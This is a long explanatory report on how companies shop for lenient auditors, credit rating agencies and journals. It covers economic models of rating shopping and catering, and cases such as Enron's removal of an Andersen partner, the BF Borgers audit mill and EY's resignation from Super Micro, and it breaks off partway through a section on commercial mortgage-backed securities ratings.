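# Audit shopping and journal shopping: how commercial pressure distorts independent assessment in finance and pharmaceuticals, and what it suggests for AI labs

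## Who chooses the assessor, who pays, and what counts as shopping

A furniture retailer has lost money for three years and owes its bank a large repayment next summer. In October its auditor, the outside accounting firm that checks its yearly accounts, tells the finance director that the next accounts will probably carry a warning that the company may not survive. The finance director describes the loan to two other accounting firms and asks how each would treat it. One sounds more hopeful. The retailer changes auditors in December and publishes its accounts in March without the warning.

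The retailer is invented, but its position is common. Investors, doctors and regulators cannot inspect every company or drug themselves, so they rely on assessors, outsiders who give an independent verdict on a company or its product. Assessors include auditors, credit rating agencies, medical journals, the ethics boards that approve research on people and, more recently, the outside bodies that test AI models. In many of these fields, the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor, an arrangement called the client-pays model. The company can then look for a lenient assessor, drop a strict one, or publish only the verdicts it likes.

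### What the assessors do

In a financial audit, an accountant examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they are accurate and follow accepted accounting principles. *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping* (Rietberg, 1988) describes four possible results. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means that the statements present the company's position fairly. A qualified opinion means that they do so except on some stated point. An adverse opinion means that they do not, and a disclaimer means that the auditor could not reach a view, generally because of missing information. At the time, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, accepted only clean opinions from public companies. Rietberg infers that auditor and client usually kept negotiating over the accounts until the auditor could give one. Readers of the published accounts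 seldom see these disagreements.

A going-concern opinion, the warning that the retailer feared, is an auditor's statement of substantial doubt that a company can stay in business over the coming year or so. In the US, auditors follow *AS 2415*, a standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The auditor starts from signs found during the ordinary audit, such as repeated losses or a loan default. If these raise substantial doubt about the company's survival for up to one year from the date of the accounts, the auditor asks how managers plan to respond (by selling assets, borrowing, cutting spending or raising new capital) and judges whether the plans are likely to work. Much of this judgment depends on forecasts from the same managers who want to avoid the warning. If substantial doubt remains, the auditor adds a paragraph to the report saying so. A company's failure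 within that year does not in itself count as evidence of a poor audit.

Many US public companies also need an opinion on their internal controls, the procedures that should prevent or catch errors and fraud in the accounts. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a single "material weakness" rules out a clean opinion, even if the accounts are right. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) describes a material weakness as a fault that leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an important misstatement. The auditor reports a lesser fault, a "significant deficiency", to the managers and the board, but it does not rule out a clean opinion. Auditors can honestly differ about which kind a fault is. Among companies above the SEC's size threshold, about 6% received an adverse opinion on controls in the years 2005 to 2011, against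 about 2% that received a going-concern opinion. In May 2026 the SEC proposed rules that would narrow the requirement. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the rules in their current form, calculates that going without this opinion would become the default for about 81% of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis.

A credit rating is an estimate of a borrower's ability to pay its debts. The usual scale, described in the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, runs from AAA down to D for default. Debt rated BBB- or higher is "investment grade", and anything lower is speculative. This distinction has legal and commercial consequences. In *Tiebreaker*, Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009) report that institutions subject to rating-based limits held more than half of all corporate bonds, and that a US life insurer had to hold over three times as much reserve capital for a BB bond as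 for a BBB one. A better rating can therefore be worth money to a borrower even when the buyers of its bonds privately doubt it.

In peer review, a journal's editor sends a submitted paper to other specialists and uses their comments to decide whether to publish it. Acceptance is a judgment about the study, but it also lends some credibility to the product being studied. Smith (2005), a former editor of the *BMJ*, writes in *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies* that doctors who receive a copy of a drug trial may not read it but will be impressed by the journal's name.

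An ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board) reviews a study on people before it begins. Its members weigh the risks to participants against the likely benefits and check that participants will know what they are agreeing to. Many hospitals and universities run their own boards, and commercial boards review studies for a fee.

| Verdict | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who relies on the verdict |
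|---|---|---|---|
| Audit opinion, with any going-concern warning | The company | The company | Shareholders, lenders, regulators |
| Opinion on internal controls | The company, which uses the same auditor | The company | Shareholders, lenders, regulators |
| Credit rating | Usually the borrower or its bank | The borrower, at the largest agencies; subscribers, at some others | Bond investors, banks, insurers, regulators |
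| Acceptance after peer review | The authors choose the journal; its editor chooses the reviewers | Subscribers, advertisers, authors and buyers of reprints; reviewers usually work unpaid | Doctors, patients, other researchers |
| Ethics board's approval | The research institution, or the sponsor where it can use a commercial board | The institution or the sponsor | Participants, regulators, journals |

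Under the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), a committee of independent directors must appoint, pay and oversee the auditor of a company listed on a US exchange. This takes the formal decision away from the managers whose accounts are being examined, although the money still comes from the company.

Charging the people who use an assessment also causes problems. Once a rating is public, anyone can use it for free, so there is little reason to pay for it. Investors who do subscribe to an agency may want its ratings to be high or low depending on what they hold, a conflict the SEC also points out.

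Journals fit the client-pays model only loosely, because a drug company doesn't pay a fee for the verdict itself. But according to Smith, a company may spend more than a million dollars on reprints of a favourable trial, with a profit margin of around 70% for the publisher. In one respect this is a stronger incentive than an audit fee, because a journal can sell reprints only of papers it has accepted, while an auditor is paid whether or not the opinion is clean.

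### Selection, payment, access and publication

A company that deals with an assessor on these terms has four ways to influence it, and the most visible is choosing the assessor. Rietberg notes that a company can replace its auditor at any time, for virtually any reason or none. The company may not need to do so, because an auditor who knows that rival firms would give a clean opinion can feel pressure without any threat from the client.

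An auditor's financial interest in a client can extend beyond the audit fee. Rietberg describes how US accounting firms in the 1980s undercut one another on audits. One venture-capital company that had been paying $40,000 to $45,000 a year accepted a bid of $12,500. The eight largest firms' income from management consulting grew by 33% between 1982 and 1984, compared with 14% for accounting and auditing. Firms could afford to charge little for an audit if it led to consulting work, but a strict opinion then put both the audit and the consulting work at risk.

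Access means what the company lets an assessor see and test, for how long, and what it lets the assessor publish about it. Outsiders most easily overlook the time limit. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, found that auditor dismissals that looked like opinion shopping came later in the reporting period than other dismissals. Companies may have switched late because this gave the new auditor less time to uncover problems, because they were waiting to learn what the old auditor would decide, or because they needed longer to find a compliant replacement. Journal editors are limited more by what they can see than by time. They can ask authors for related studies, but according to Smith they have no other way to know which studies remain unpublished.

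How a client shops depends partly on whether it can hide an assessment it dislikes. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) describes how banks could do this with ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities paid from a pool of other debts. Until the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, a bank that could not get the rating it wanted could pay a small contract-breaking fee and keep the rating hidden. A listed company must file its audit opinion with its accounts, so it has to act before the auditor signs. Researchers therefore look for opinion shopping in auditor dismissals, and for ratings shopping in which agencies are missing from a security's published ratings.

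### Shopping and what lies close to it

Opinion shopping is hiring, keeping or dismissing an auditor in order to get a more favourable audit opinion. A company that changes firms for a lower fee or better service is not opinion shopping. Newton and colleagues also count companies that keep their auditor when a new one would be more likely to find fault. The SEC's 1985 wording, which Rietberg quotes, was narrower. It required a company to change accountants and to look for one who would interpret accounting principles in a way that obscured the real economics of a transaction. The broader definition is easier to study because statistics can suggest that companies act to get better opinions, whereas showing that a particular opinion misled anyone requires going through the accounts.

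In rating shopping, an issuer sounds out several rating agencies and publishes only the most favourable ratings. Suppose three agencies, all honest, rate the same bond A, BBB and BB, and the issuer publishes only the A. No agency has bent its rules, but ratings published this way will be too high on average. In catering, the assessor loosens its own standards to win or keep clients. The two need different remedies. If agencies hold to their standards, Griffin and colleagues explain, investors who know which agencies the issuer approached can allow for the missing ratings. That knowledge helps much less once the published ratings are themselves inflated. In practice shopping and catering occur together, because agencies have a reason to cater only when issuers can shop.

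Journal shopping is choosing a journal for its likely leniency or marketing value, or resubmitting a rejected paper elsewhere without fixing its flaws. Resubmission alone is little evidence of shopping, because researchers routinely send rejected papers to other journals, often because the first editor found the subject too narrow.

Selective disclosure means publishing favourable results and withholding the others, and it does not require a second assessor. Smith's list of methods for drug trials includes measuring many outcomes and publishing only the good ones, and running a trial at many centres and publishing only the results from those where the drug did well. A reviewer may then approve a paper in which every number is correct.

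None of this requires fraud or bribery. Fraud means deceiving the assessor or the public about the facts, for instance by recording sales that never happened, but the furniture retailer told both accounting firms the truth about its loan. A bribe pays for a particular verdict, while an audit fee is lawful and is owed whatever the auditor concludes. The fee influences the auditor through the prospect of earning another one next year.

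Honest disagreement is hard to tell from shopping. In Rietberg's example, a manufacturer moves expensive research into a new subsidiary, sells the subsidiary's shares to outsiders and lends it money on terms that would let the manufacturer take shares instead of repayment. The auditor wants the subsidiary's costs included in the parent's accounts, but a second firm would allow separate accounts. Accounting standards leave some room for such differences, and defenders of the practice compare it to getting a second medical opinion. Rietberg rejects the comparison because a patient wants the truth and has to live with it, while a company that shops already knows which answer it wants and wants it to show to investors and creditors. This distinction is sound in principle but of limited help in an actual case, because a company that sincerely believes its auditor is wrong will also look for a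 firm that agrees with it.

### Three explanations for a better verdict

The public record of the furniture retailer shows a new auditor and no warning. The new auditor may be more lenient, or it may have better information, because it knows the furniture trade or has seen a letter from the bank that its predecessor had not. Or the company may have improved between October and March, by renewing the loan or closing its worst shops. All three explanations can leave the same record, so researchers need a way to tell them apart, whatever kind of evidence about shopping they use.

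A company that gets a better opinion after changing auditors may have improved its controls, which is a serious alternative to the shopping explanation. Newton and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies with adverse opinions on their controls were more likely than others to dismiss their auditors and to choose higher-quality replacements. Under the PCAOB's *AS 6115*, a company that has fixed a weakness can ask an auditor to confirm it, but this check is voluntary, so its absence does not show that the weakness persists.

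Regulation gives bond issuers a further motive to seek extra credit ratings. Bongaerts and colleagues report that US corporate bonds between 2000 and 2008 were usually classified by the lower of two ratings or the middle of three. A bond rated BBB- by one agency and BB+ by another was therefore speculative. A third rating of BBB- or better would lift it to investment grade, and a lower one would leave it speculative. An issuer in this position had good reason to buy a third rating, even from an agency that was not lenient and had nothing new to tell investors.

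The reasons companies give for changing auditors are little help in identifying shopping. The number of US public companies that changed auditors rose by 75% between 1981 and 1984, and 19% of those that changed had recently received some form of qualified opinion. According to Rietberg, not one named the opinion as its reason. About 70% of the companies that changed in 1984 mentioned lower fees and better service, which may well have been true of most of them.

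Comparing opinions before and after a change of auditor can make a company that recovered look like a successful shopper, and it can also hide the benefit to a company that did shop. If the retailer's old auditor would have issued the warning with a probability of 80% and the new one with a probability of 50%, the change has cut the risk by 30 percentage points. But half of the companies in this position will still get the warning, and someone who looks only at them will conclude that shopping is futile. Lennox makes a related criticism of earlier US studies, which compared the outgoing auditor's last opinion with the incoming auditor's first and left out the companies that had kept their auditors. Researchers need to compare the verdict a company received with the one it would have received had it chosen differently, which they can only estimate. Studying changes of auditor also misses the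 cases where an auditor gives way for fear of losing the client, because no change takes place.

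## Models of how choosing the assessor distorts the verdict

Suppose a product has a serious flaw and any competent, honest assessor has an 80% chance of finding it. A company that consults one assessor has a 20% chance of a clean verdict. If it consults three who work independently, all three will find the flaw only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which leaves a 49% chance of at least one clean verdict. With five, the chance is 67%. The company can publish a clean verdict and withhold the others, even though every assessor has done its job properly.

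The same thing happens with scores. If the assessors' errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, a single score is right on average, but the highest of several is on average too high. The table gives the excess in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

| Assessors consulted | Chance that a flawed product gets at least one clean verdict | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Chance that a product with a clean verdict is flawed |
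|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 0.56 | 8% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.85 | 11% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.16 | 14% |

The last column assumes that one product in five has the flaw and that assessors never fail a sound product. Without a verdict, a buyer faces a 20% risk of getting a flawed product. A clean verdict cuts that risk to about 5% if the company consulted one assessor, but only to about 14% if it could pick from five, so the verdict loses more than half of its value to the buyer.

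These figures assume that the assessors make their mistakes independently. A company gains most from shopping when honest assessors disagree. Five auditors who all rely on the same forecast from the company's managers will tend to miss the same problem, so the company gains less by asking all five. For scores, a correlation of 0.75 between the assessors' errors halves the excess.

### Disagreement and complexity

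In *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) built a model of rating shopping around this disagreement. Each agency gives its honest, unbiased opinion of an asset, and the issuer can shop among the ratings before auctioning the asset to investors. If the asset is simple, the ratings are nearly the same and the issuer has little reason to collect more than one. If it is complex enough, the ratings differ and shopping becomes profitable.

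Suppose an issuer gets ratings from three agencies, whose errors are measured in notches, the single steps on the rating scale. If the standard deviation of the errors is a tenth of a notch, the highest of the three ratings will be too high by less than a tenth of a notch on average. If it is two notches, the highest rating will be too high by about 1.7 notches on average, which an issuer may well find worth an extra fee.

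The model tries to explain the timing of the inflated ratings that came to light in the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp point out that issuers had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s, and until shortly before the crisis, upgrades were more common than downgrades. The conflict of interest was therefore much older than the inflation. They argue that issuers had little use for shopping until they began to sell securities complex enough for agencies to disagree about. If they are right, a long record of reliable verdicts under the client-pays model is weak evidence that the verdicts will stay reliable once the products become harder to judge.

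The model also works only if investors fail to allow for the selection. If they knew they were seeing the best of three ratings, they could subtract the average excess and pay a fair price.

### Silence as bad news

Investors might go further and draw conclusions from the missing ratings. Suppose everyone knows that three agencies have rated a bond, but the issuer publishes only two of the ratings. Investors will assume that the third is about as bad as hidden ratings usually are, so an issuer whose hidden rating is better than that would gain by publishing it. Once such issuers publish, the ratings that remain hidden are worse on average. Investors lower their estimate of hidden ratings accordingly, which gives the next-best group of issuers a reason to publish too. In the end only the worst possible rating stays hidden. Economists call this process unravelling, and it removes the bias without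 any rule that forces issuers to publish.

Unravelling works only if investors know which agencies the issuer has approached. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, model the case where they do not. An issuer has a project that may be good or bad, and it knows no more than investors do about which. It can buy a rating from one agency, look at the result and then decide whether to buy one from a second. Both agencies are honest but make mistakes. The issuer publishes the ratings it likes and sells the project to fully rational investors.

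If investors can see which ratings the issuer has bought, the issuer publishes every rating it buys. It buys only one because, given the costs in the model, a second rating is worth less than it costs to produce.

If investors cannot see which ratings an issuer has bought, they cannot tell whether an issuer with one published high rating bought only that one or also bought a low one and hid it. If they assumed that nothing was hidden, and the fee was low enough, every issuer with one high rating would buy a second, publish it if it was high and hide it if it was low. In the outcome that Sangiorgi and Spatt analyse most closely, some issuers shop in this way and others do not, and investors pay a reduced price to all of those that publish a single rating.

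In their numerical example, 40% of projects are good and pay back twice the investment, the others pay nothing, and each agency is right 90% of the time. An issuer whose first rating is high buys a second with a probability of 68%. A single high rating would imply a 14% chance of failure if no ratings were hidden, but because some issuers hide a low one, the chance is 29%. Investors allow for this and pay about 1.43 for each 1.00 invested, instead of 1.71. They break even on average, but they lose when the issuer has hidden a low rating, because the project is then worth only 0.80. The issuer would not have started that project if it had had to show both ratings.

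Rational investors can therefore correct the average price without recovering the information that the issuer has hidden. Bond buyers seem to make some correction. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (Kronlund, 2019) found that buyers demand higher yields on corporate bonds whose ratings are biased upwards. Even if investors corrected the average price perfectly, bad projects would still get money and honest issuers with a single rating would still sell too cheaply.

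In this model, the agencies profit from secrecy, because issuers will pay more to try for a good rating if they can hide a bad one. Sangiorgi and Spatt show that if agencies could choose whether to announce their contacts with issuers, they would not both do so, since one could do better by keeping quiet and raising its fee. Issuers would be better off if they could promise not to shop, but they cannot make that promise believable.

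A rule therefore need only make public that an issuer has asked an agency for a rating, and unravelling should then lead the issuer to disclose the rating itself. But it is hard to define what counts as asking. Issuers and agencies have some freedom to call a conversation a preliminary assessment rather than a request, and a company can learn a good deal from an informal chat.

Counting published ratings does not reliably detect shopping either. Since investors distrust a lone rating, an issuer has a reason to buy a second and, if it is good, publish both. A bond with two high ratings may therefore come from an issuer that was prepared to hide one of them if it had been low.

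### Strict and friendly certifiers

Readers often know something about how strict an assessor is, so a company that wants to persuade them has to consider this when choosing one. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes a sponsor, such as an author, a securities issuer or a technology owner, who needs a certifier's endorsement to win over users. Certifiers differ in how much they favour the sponsor's interests over the users'. The sponsor's chosen certifier studies the offering and decides whether to endorse it, sometimes demanding changes to the price or design first. A tough certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval persuades more users or lets the sponsor charge them more.

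Suppose a drug company is choosing between two journals (the figures here are invented). The strict journal accepts 30% of papers like this one, and the lenient journal accepts 80%. If doctors are sceptical about the drug, a paper published in the strict journal might convince 40% of them, and one in the lenient journal 10%. The company should then try the strict journal, because submitting there will convince 12% of doctors on average, compared with 8% for the lenient journal. If doctors already like the drug, a published paper might convince 70% of them in the strict journal and 50% in the lenient one. The lenient journal is then the better choice, with an average of 40% convinced, compared with 21% for the strict journal.

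Lerner and Tirole also find that, in general, sponsors with more attractive offerings go to friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. Consistent with this, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole report evidence in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* that, among the bodies that set technical standards for industries, those friendlier to sponsors tended to attract higher-quality standards. A company's choice of a lenient assessor is therefore not, by itself, a sign that it has something to hide.

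Probably the best theoretical case for letting companies choose their assessors is that a sponsor has no use for a certifier that approves everything, because its approval persuades nobody. In *Certifying New Technologies*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005) argue more precisely that a standard-setting body is an effective certifier if and only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. Regulation may also do little good. In the forum-shopping model, it cannot improve on sponsors' own choices when their offerings are mildly attractive, and partial regulation makes society worse off when the offerings are attractive.

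The argument depends on users knowing how strict each certifier is and responding to it. It is also weaker when sponsors can hide refusals. In a later model by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, which Bolton and two colleagues describe in the paper discussed below, sellers may try the strictest certifier first and then move to easier ones, as long as users can't see the earlier refusal. Researchers do much the same with journals, and a reader who finds a paper in a middling journal doesn't know whether better ones have already rejected it.

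### Assessors who bend their standards

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) allows agencies to lie, so its model covers catering as well as shopping. An agency privately judges whether an investment is good or bad, then shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rating. No issuer pays for a bad rating, so an agency that wants its fee has to propose a good one. But if the agency gives a good rating to an investment it privately thinks is bad, and the investment defaults, investors find out that it lied and ignore its ratings from then on.

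The agency inflates the rating whenever the fee exceeds the expected cost of exposure. That cost is the probability that the agency's private view was correct, times the probability that a bad investment defaults, times the value of the agency's future business. For example, suppose its private views are right 90% of the time and 20% of bad investments default. The chance of exposure is then 18%, and honesty is more profitable only if the future business is worth more than about 5.6 times the fee. In a boom, when perhaps 5% of bad investments default, the future business has to be worth more than 22 times the fee.

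Some investors in these securities are sophisticated and understand the agency's incentives, while others are trusting and take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues suggest that some pension-fund managers are trusting because their pay depends little on how the investments perform. The more trusting investors there are, the more an issuer can earn from a good rating and the more the agency can charge for one. A boom thus both raises the reward for inflating ratings and lowers the risk.

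When agencies call everything good, their ratings contain no information. Sophisticated investors refuse to pay the inflated price, while trusting investors buy too much. In the model, this leaves society worse off than if there were no rating agencies.

Competition can make matters worse even when the rating agencies are honest. If each is right 90% of the time, a bad investment has a 10% chance of a good rating from a single agency and a 19% chance of at least one good rating from two. The issuer publishes the good rating, and trusting investors overpay. A second agency also makes good investments less likely to go without a good rating, since two agencies seldom both misjudge them. But Bolton and colleagues find that when enough investors are trusting, the losses outweigh this benefit, and society does better with one honest agency than with two.

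Competition would still help if it made agencies honest, because two honest agencies are better than one dishonest one. In the basic model, it can do so only when there are few trusting investors, and it is more likely to when a second rating would add little information. A good rating then earns a fee too small to be worth lying for. This advantage disappears in a two-period version, where the penalty for lying is losing the next period's profits. Competition reduces the profit from lying now and the profit from being believed later in the same proportion, so two competing agencies are honest under the same condition as a single agency.

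The case against competition is narrow, however. It depends on a substantial group of investors who do not learn to discount ratings, and the two-period version models very simply how agencies build and lose a reputation. In an earlier model of banks that recommend their own products, the same three economists found that competition made the banks less inclined to oversell. The results differ because an issuer can buy ratings from both agencies, so the agencies are not always competing for the same sale.

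The model also shows that two remedies solve different problems. If issuers must pay before they see the rating, agencies have no reason to inflate it, but issuers can still hide ratings they dislike. Requiring publication of every rating bought prevents this. Together the two rules give the best outcome that the accuracy of the ratings allows. But an agency that has already been paid has less reason to spend money on careful analysis, so Bolton and colleagues also want a regulator to oversee the agencies' methods.

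Griffin and colleagues sort theories of inflated ratings by whether they assume that agencies are honest or that agencies bend their ratings. The statistical studies later in the report test the two kinds of theory against each other.

### When a threat of dismissal works

*Audit Pricing and Independence* (Magee and Tseng, 1990) examines how an auditor's independence depends partly on how profitable its future work for the client is. An example with invented figures shows when a client's threat to leave could influence the auditor.

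Suppose an auditor expects to earn 20,000 dollars a year above its costs from a client for the next five years, or 100,000 in total. The client threatens to dismiss the auditor unless it leaves out a going-concern warning. Complying would expose the auditor to lawsuits and damage to its reputation, with an expected cost of 60,000. If the auditor believes the threat, it is better off complying. If its fees only just covered its costs, it would lose nothing by being dismissed and could ignore the threat.

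The client must also gain from carrying out the threat. Suppose a clean opinion is worth $200,000 to the client and changing auditors costs $50,000. The client gains from leaving only if the next auditor is more than 25% likely to give a clean opinion. If every competent firm would issue the warning, leaving would not get the client a clean opinion, and the auditor knows it. Clear accounting standards make firms more likely to agree, so they can protect an auditor's independence even though the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

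Low opening bids weaken the auditor's position. A firm that takes on an audit at a loss, as the winning bidder for the venture-capital company in Rietberg's account may have done, has to earn the money back in later years, so it has more to lose if the client leaves early.

### Changing auditors to convey better information

Honest assessors also give sound companies bad verdicts. If an auditor wrongly issues warnings to 20% of healthy companies, those companies and their shareholders benefit from a second opinion. The chance that three auditors who err independently would all make this mistake about the same company is below 1%. A ban on changing auditors would stop some shopping but leave more of these errors uncorrected.

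*Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement* (Dye, 1991) models companies that change auditors because of what the companies know. If a company and its auditor have the same information, and the accounts can convey it, then under fairly general conditions the company never replaces the auditor. Replacement becomes likely when the company knows more than its auditor and the published reports reflect only what the auditor knows. A change is more likely when the company's information is better and the auditor's is worse.

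The furniture retailer shows how this might happen. Its finance director has had several friendly meetings with the bank and is confident that the loan will be renewed, but has nothing in writing. The auditor can't rely on the director's confidence and plans to issue the warning. A firm that knows how the bank usually treats furniture retailers might reasonably be more hopeful. If the retailer changes firms for this reason, its new accounts will give investors a truer picture than they would have under the old auditor.

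Dye's model and opinion shopping both predict that companies will replace auditors who take a poor view of them. Later failure rates can help distinguish the two explanations. If the companies that switched really did know something good, they should fail less often than similar companies that received the warning and kept their auditors.

Share prices may help too, but they need careful interpretation. In the model in *Auditor Independence, Dismissal Threats, and the Market Reaction to Auditor Switches*, the market's response to a change of auditor depends on the company's previous audit opinion, and some changes are good for investors. A study that averages the price response over all changes could therefore mix good news with bad and find very little.

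Dye's explanation is least convincing when the company could easily have shown its auditor the evidence. A signed letter from the bank would normally solve the retailer's problem, so the retailer would not need to change auditors.

### Choosing scientists by their methods

Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that a company can also influence a whole field of research just by funding scientists whose methods already tend to favour its products. It doesn't have to hide results or pressure anyone. Their main example is drugs for irregular heartbeats.

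In the late 1970s many cardiologists believed that suppressing arrhythmias would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse and thought most patients needed no treatment. His group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether patients died. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, were more enthusiastic and measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats. Their method took days or weeks, while a study of deaths took years and cost far more.

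Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. The companies organised a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker there called it "unreasonably expensive" to measure whether the drugs prevented cardiac deaths. Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled their contracts with him. Researchers who stayed with the favourable method kept receiving money, published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. The method became standard, even among researchers with no industry funding.

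In 1989 a large randomised study, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had caused tens of thousands of deaths, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth's published views did not change after he began working with industry. On Holman and Bruner's reading, the companies did not need to exploit the scientists' conflicts of interest, because they had picked people who sincerely agreed with them. Evidence that a scientist's opinions stayed the same after taking industry money therefore does not rule out this kind of bias.

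In a historical case, funding may have influenced the researchers unconsciously, so Holman and Bruner also ran a computer simulation that ruled this out. Twenty simulated researchers choose between giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and giving no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. Their methods differ, so the drug looks better to some than to others. In each round, they test whichever option they currently think is better, share the results and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Occasionally a researcher leaves. The replacement copies the methods of an existing researcher and is more likely to copy one who runs many trials.

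A company then pays for extra trials by every researcher whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is. These researchers now produce more of the shared evidence and train more of the newcomers. The research community as a whole becomes less likely to settle on the right answer, which is no treatment, and the effect grows with funding. When all the researchers use the same unbiased methods, the company has nobody to select and its money does no harm.

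The simulation shows that this mechanism can work on its own, but not how much of the real disaster it caused. The simulated researchers never check whether a colleague's method is sound, although real scientists sometimes do. The 1989 trial was one such check, and researchers with industry funding helped lead it.

The simulation gives a reason for caution about independent funding as a cure. When Holman and Bruner added a public funder that supported the most productive researchers, the group did worse, because company money had made researchers with favourable methods more productive, which helped them win public grants too. Public funding improved the group's accuracy only when the funder ignored company-funded trials when choosing whom to support. In the real case, many of the industry-funded researchers also held grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

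## Cases on record: auditors and credit rating agencies

The models describe how a client could pressure an assessor. Court, regulatory and congressional files show what some clients and assessors did, often through emails and notes that the writers did not expect outsiders to read.

### Enron's complaint about an Andersen partner

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, a Houston energy company, until Enron collapsed at the end of 2001. Carl Bass was a partner in Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting questions. He began objecting in 1999 to the partnerships and other entities that Enron kept off its books, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. In 2000 he questioned a deal with the video-rental chain Blockbuster on which Enron wanted to report a $50 million gain. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was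 Removed* quotes an Andersen executive's handwritten note, "Client sees need to replace Carl," from internal Andersen papers that a US House committee later released.

Enron, Andersen's largest client in Houston, complained in March 2001 that Bass was too "cynical" about its transactions, and Andersen took him off Enron matters. He had already lost audit work on an Enron subsidiary in 1999 because the company thought him "too rule-oriented". Fox News' *Andersen Partner* reported that Bass testified that David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, appealed to Enron on his behalf and that Enron's chief accounting officer refused.

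Enron could influence which people inside Andersen its auditors consulted, so it did not need to change auditors. A researcher looking for opinion shopping in auditor dismissals would miss this case. The notes and testimony are good evidence that Enron asked for Bass's removal and that Andersen complied. They are weaker evidence that his removal changed the audit, since Andersen had disregarded his warnings while he was still advising on Enron.

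Enron's dislike of Bass does not prove that his work was sound. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy listed him among the Andersen accountants it wanted to discipline in *Texas Board Seeks Disciplinary Action Against Seven Accountants Involved in Enron Case* (2005). The board later took away his licence for violating professional standards in his audits, according to the Associated Press' *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron*. Some accounting experts were astonished, and one former professor told the news agency that Bass deserved a medal.

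### A seller of sham audits

A company that wants little scrutiny could also hire an audit firm that hardly checks anything. In May 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a firm with hundreds of public-company clients that the SEC's head of enforcement called a "sham audit mill". More than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023 had included the firm's deficient audits and reviews. According to Debevoise's *SEC Charges Now-Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers* (2024), the firm was fined $12 million and its owner $2 million, and both were permanently banned from practising as accountants before the SEC.

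The case shows that BF Borgers sold large numbers of very weak audits for years, but not that its clients were looking for them. According to CFO Dive, the firm falsely told clients that its work would meet PCAOB standards and fabricated documents to make it look as if it did. Some companies may have hired the firm because they expected leniency, while others may have wanted a cheap audit or believed they were getting a proper one. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to know what each company had heard about BF Borgers and whether the company's previous auditor had raised objections.

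The case also limits Lerner and Tirole's argument that a certifier who approves everything is useless to its clients. A public company has to file audited accounts, so even an audit opinion that persuades no investor lets the company meet a legal requirement.

### When the auditor resigns

EY resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, a server maker, in October 2024, in the middle of the annual audit. The company later engaged BDO, another large firm. A list of auditor changes would show only that a company in a dispute with its auditor had found a new one, not that the auditor had resigned.

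In July, EY, Super Micro Computer's auditor, raised concerns about transparency and the company's controls over its financial reporting, and the board commissioned a review. ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits* reports that what EY learned during the review led it to question the company's commitment to integrity and the board's independence from the chief executive. EY resigned, writing that it could no longer rely on what the managers and the board's audit committee told it, according to the letter quoted in Capital Brief's *Super Micro Computer's auditor EY walks, citing integrity concerns*. Super Micro disagreed with the decision and did not expect to have to correct its past accounts.

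By resigning, EY gave up future fees from Super Micro. The resignation also gave investors information that a quiet dismissal would have kept from them, and the shares fell by about a third. It does not prove that the accounts were wrong or explain why Super Micro chose BDO. A company can still look for a lenient auditor after a strict one resigns.

### How banks chose rating agencies

In its 2011 report on the financial crisis, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that rating shopping during the housing boom had driven the agencies into a "race to the bottom" as each tried to protect its market share. Financial Advisor's *Ratings Shopping Imperiled by Move Against S&P* cites this finding and describes the same practice several years after the boom, in the market for commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS).

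CMBS are bonds repaid from a pool of loans on offices, shops, hotels and other commercial property. If borrowers default, holders of the lowest-ranked bonds bear the losses first, so these bonds act as a cushion for the AAA bonds at the top. With a cushion of 20%, a $100 million pool has to lose $20 million before holders of AAA bonds lose anything. The bank that issues the bonds prefers a smaller cushion because it can then sell more of them as AAA, at a higher price. On a $1.5 billion deal, cutting the cushion from 20% to 14.5% lets the bank sell another $82.5 million of bonds as AAA.

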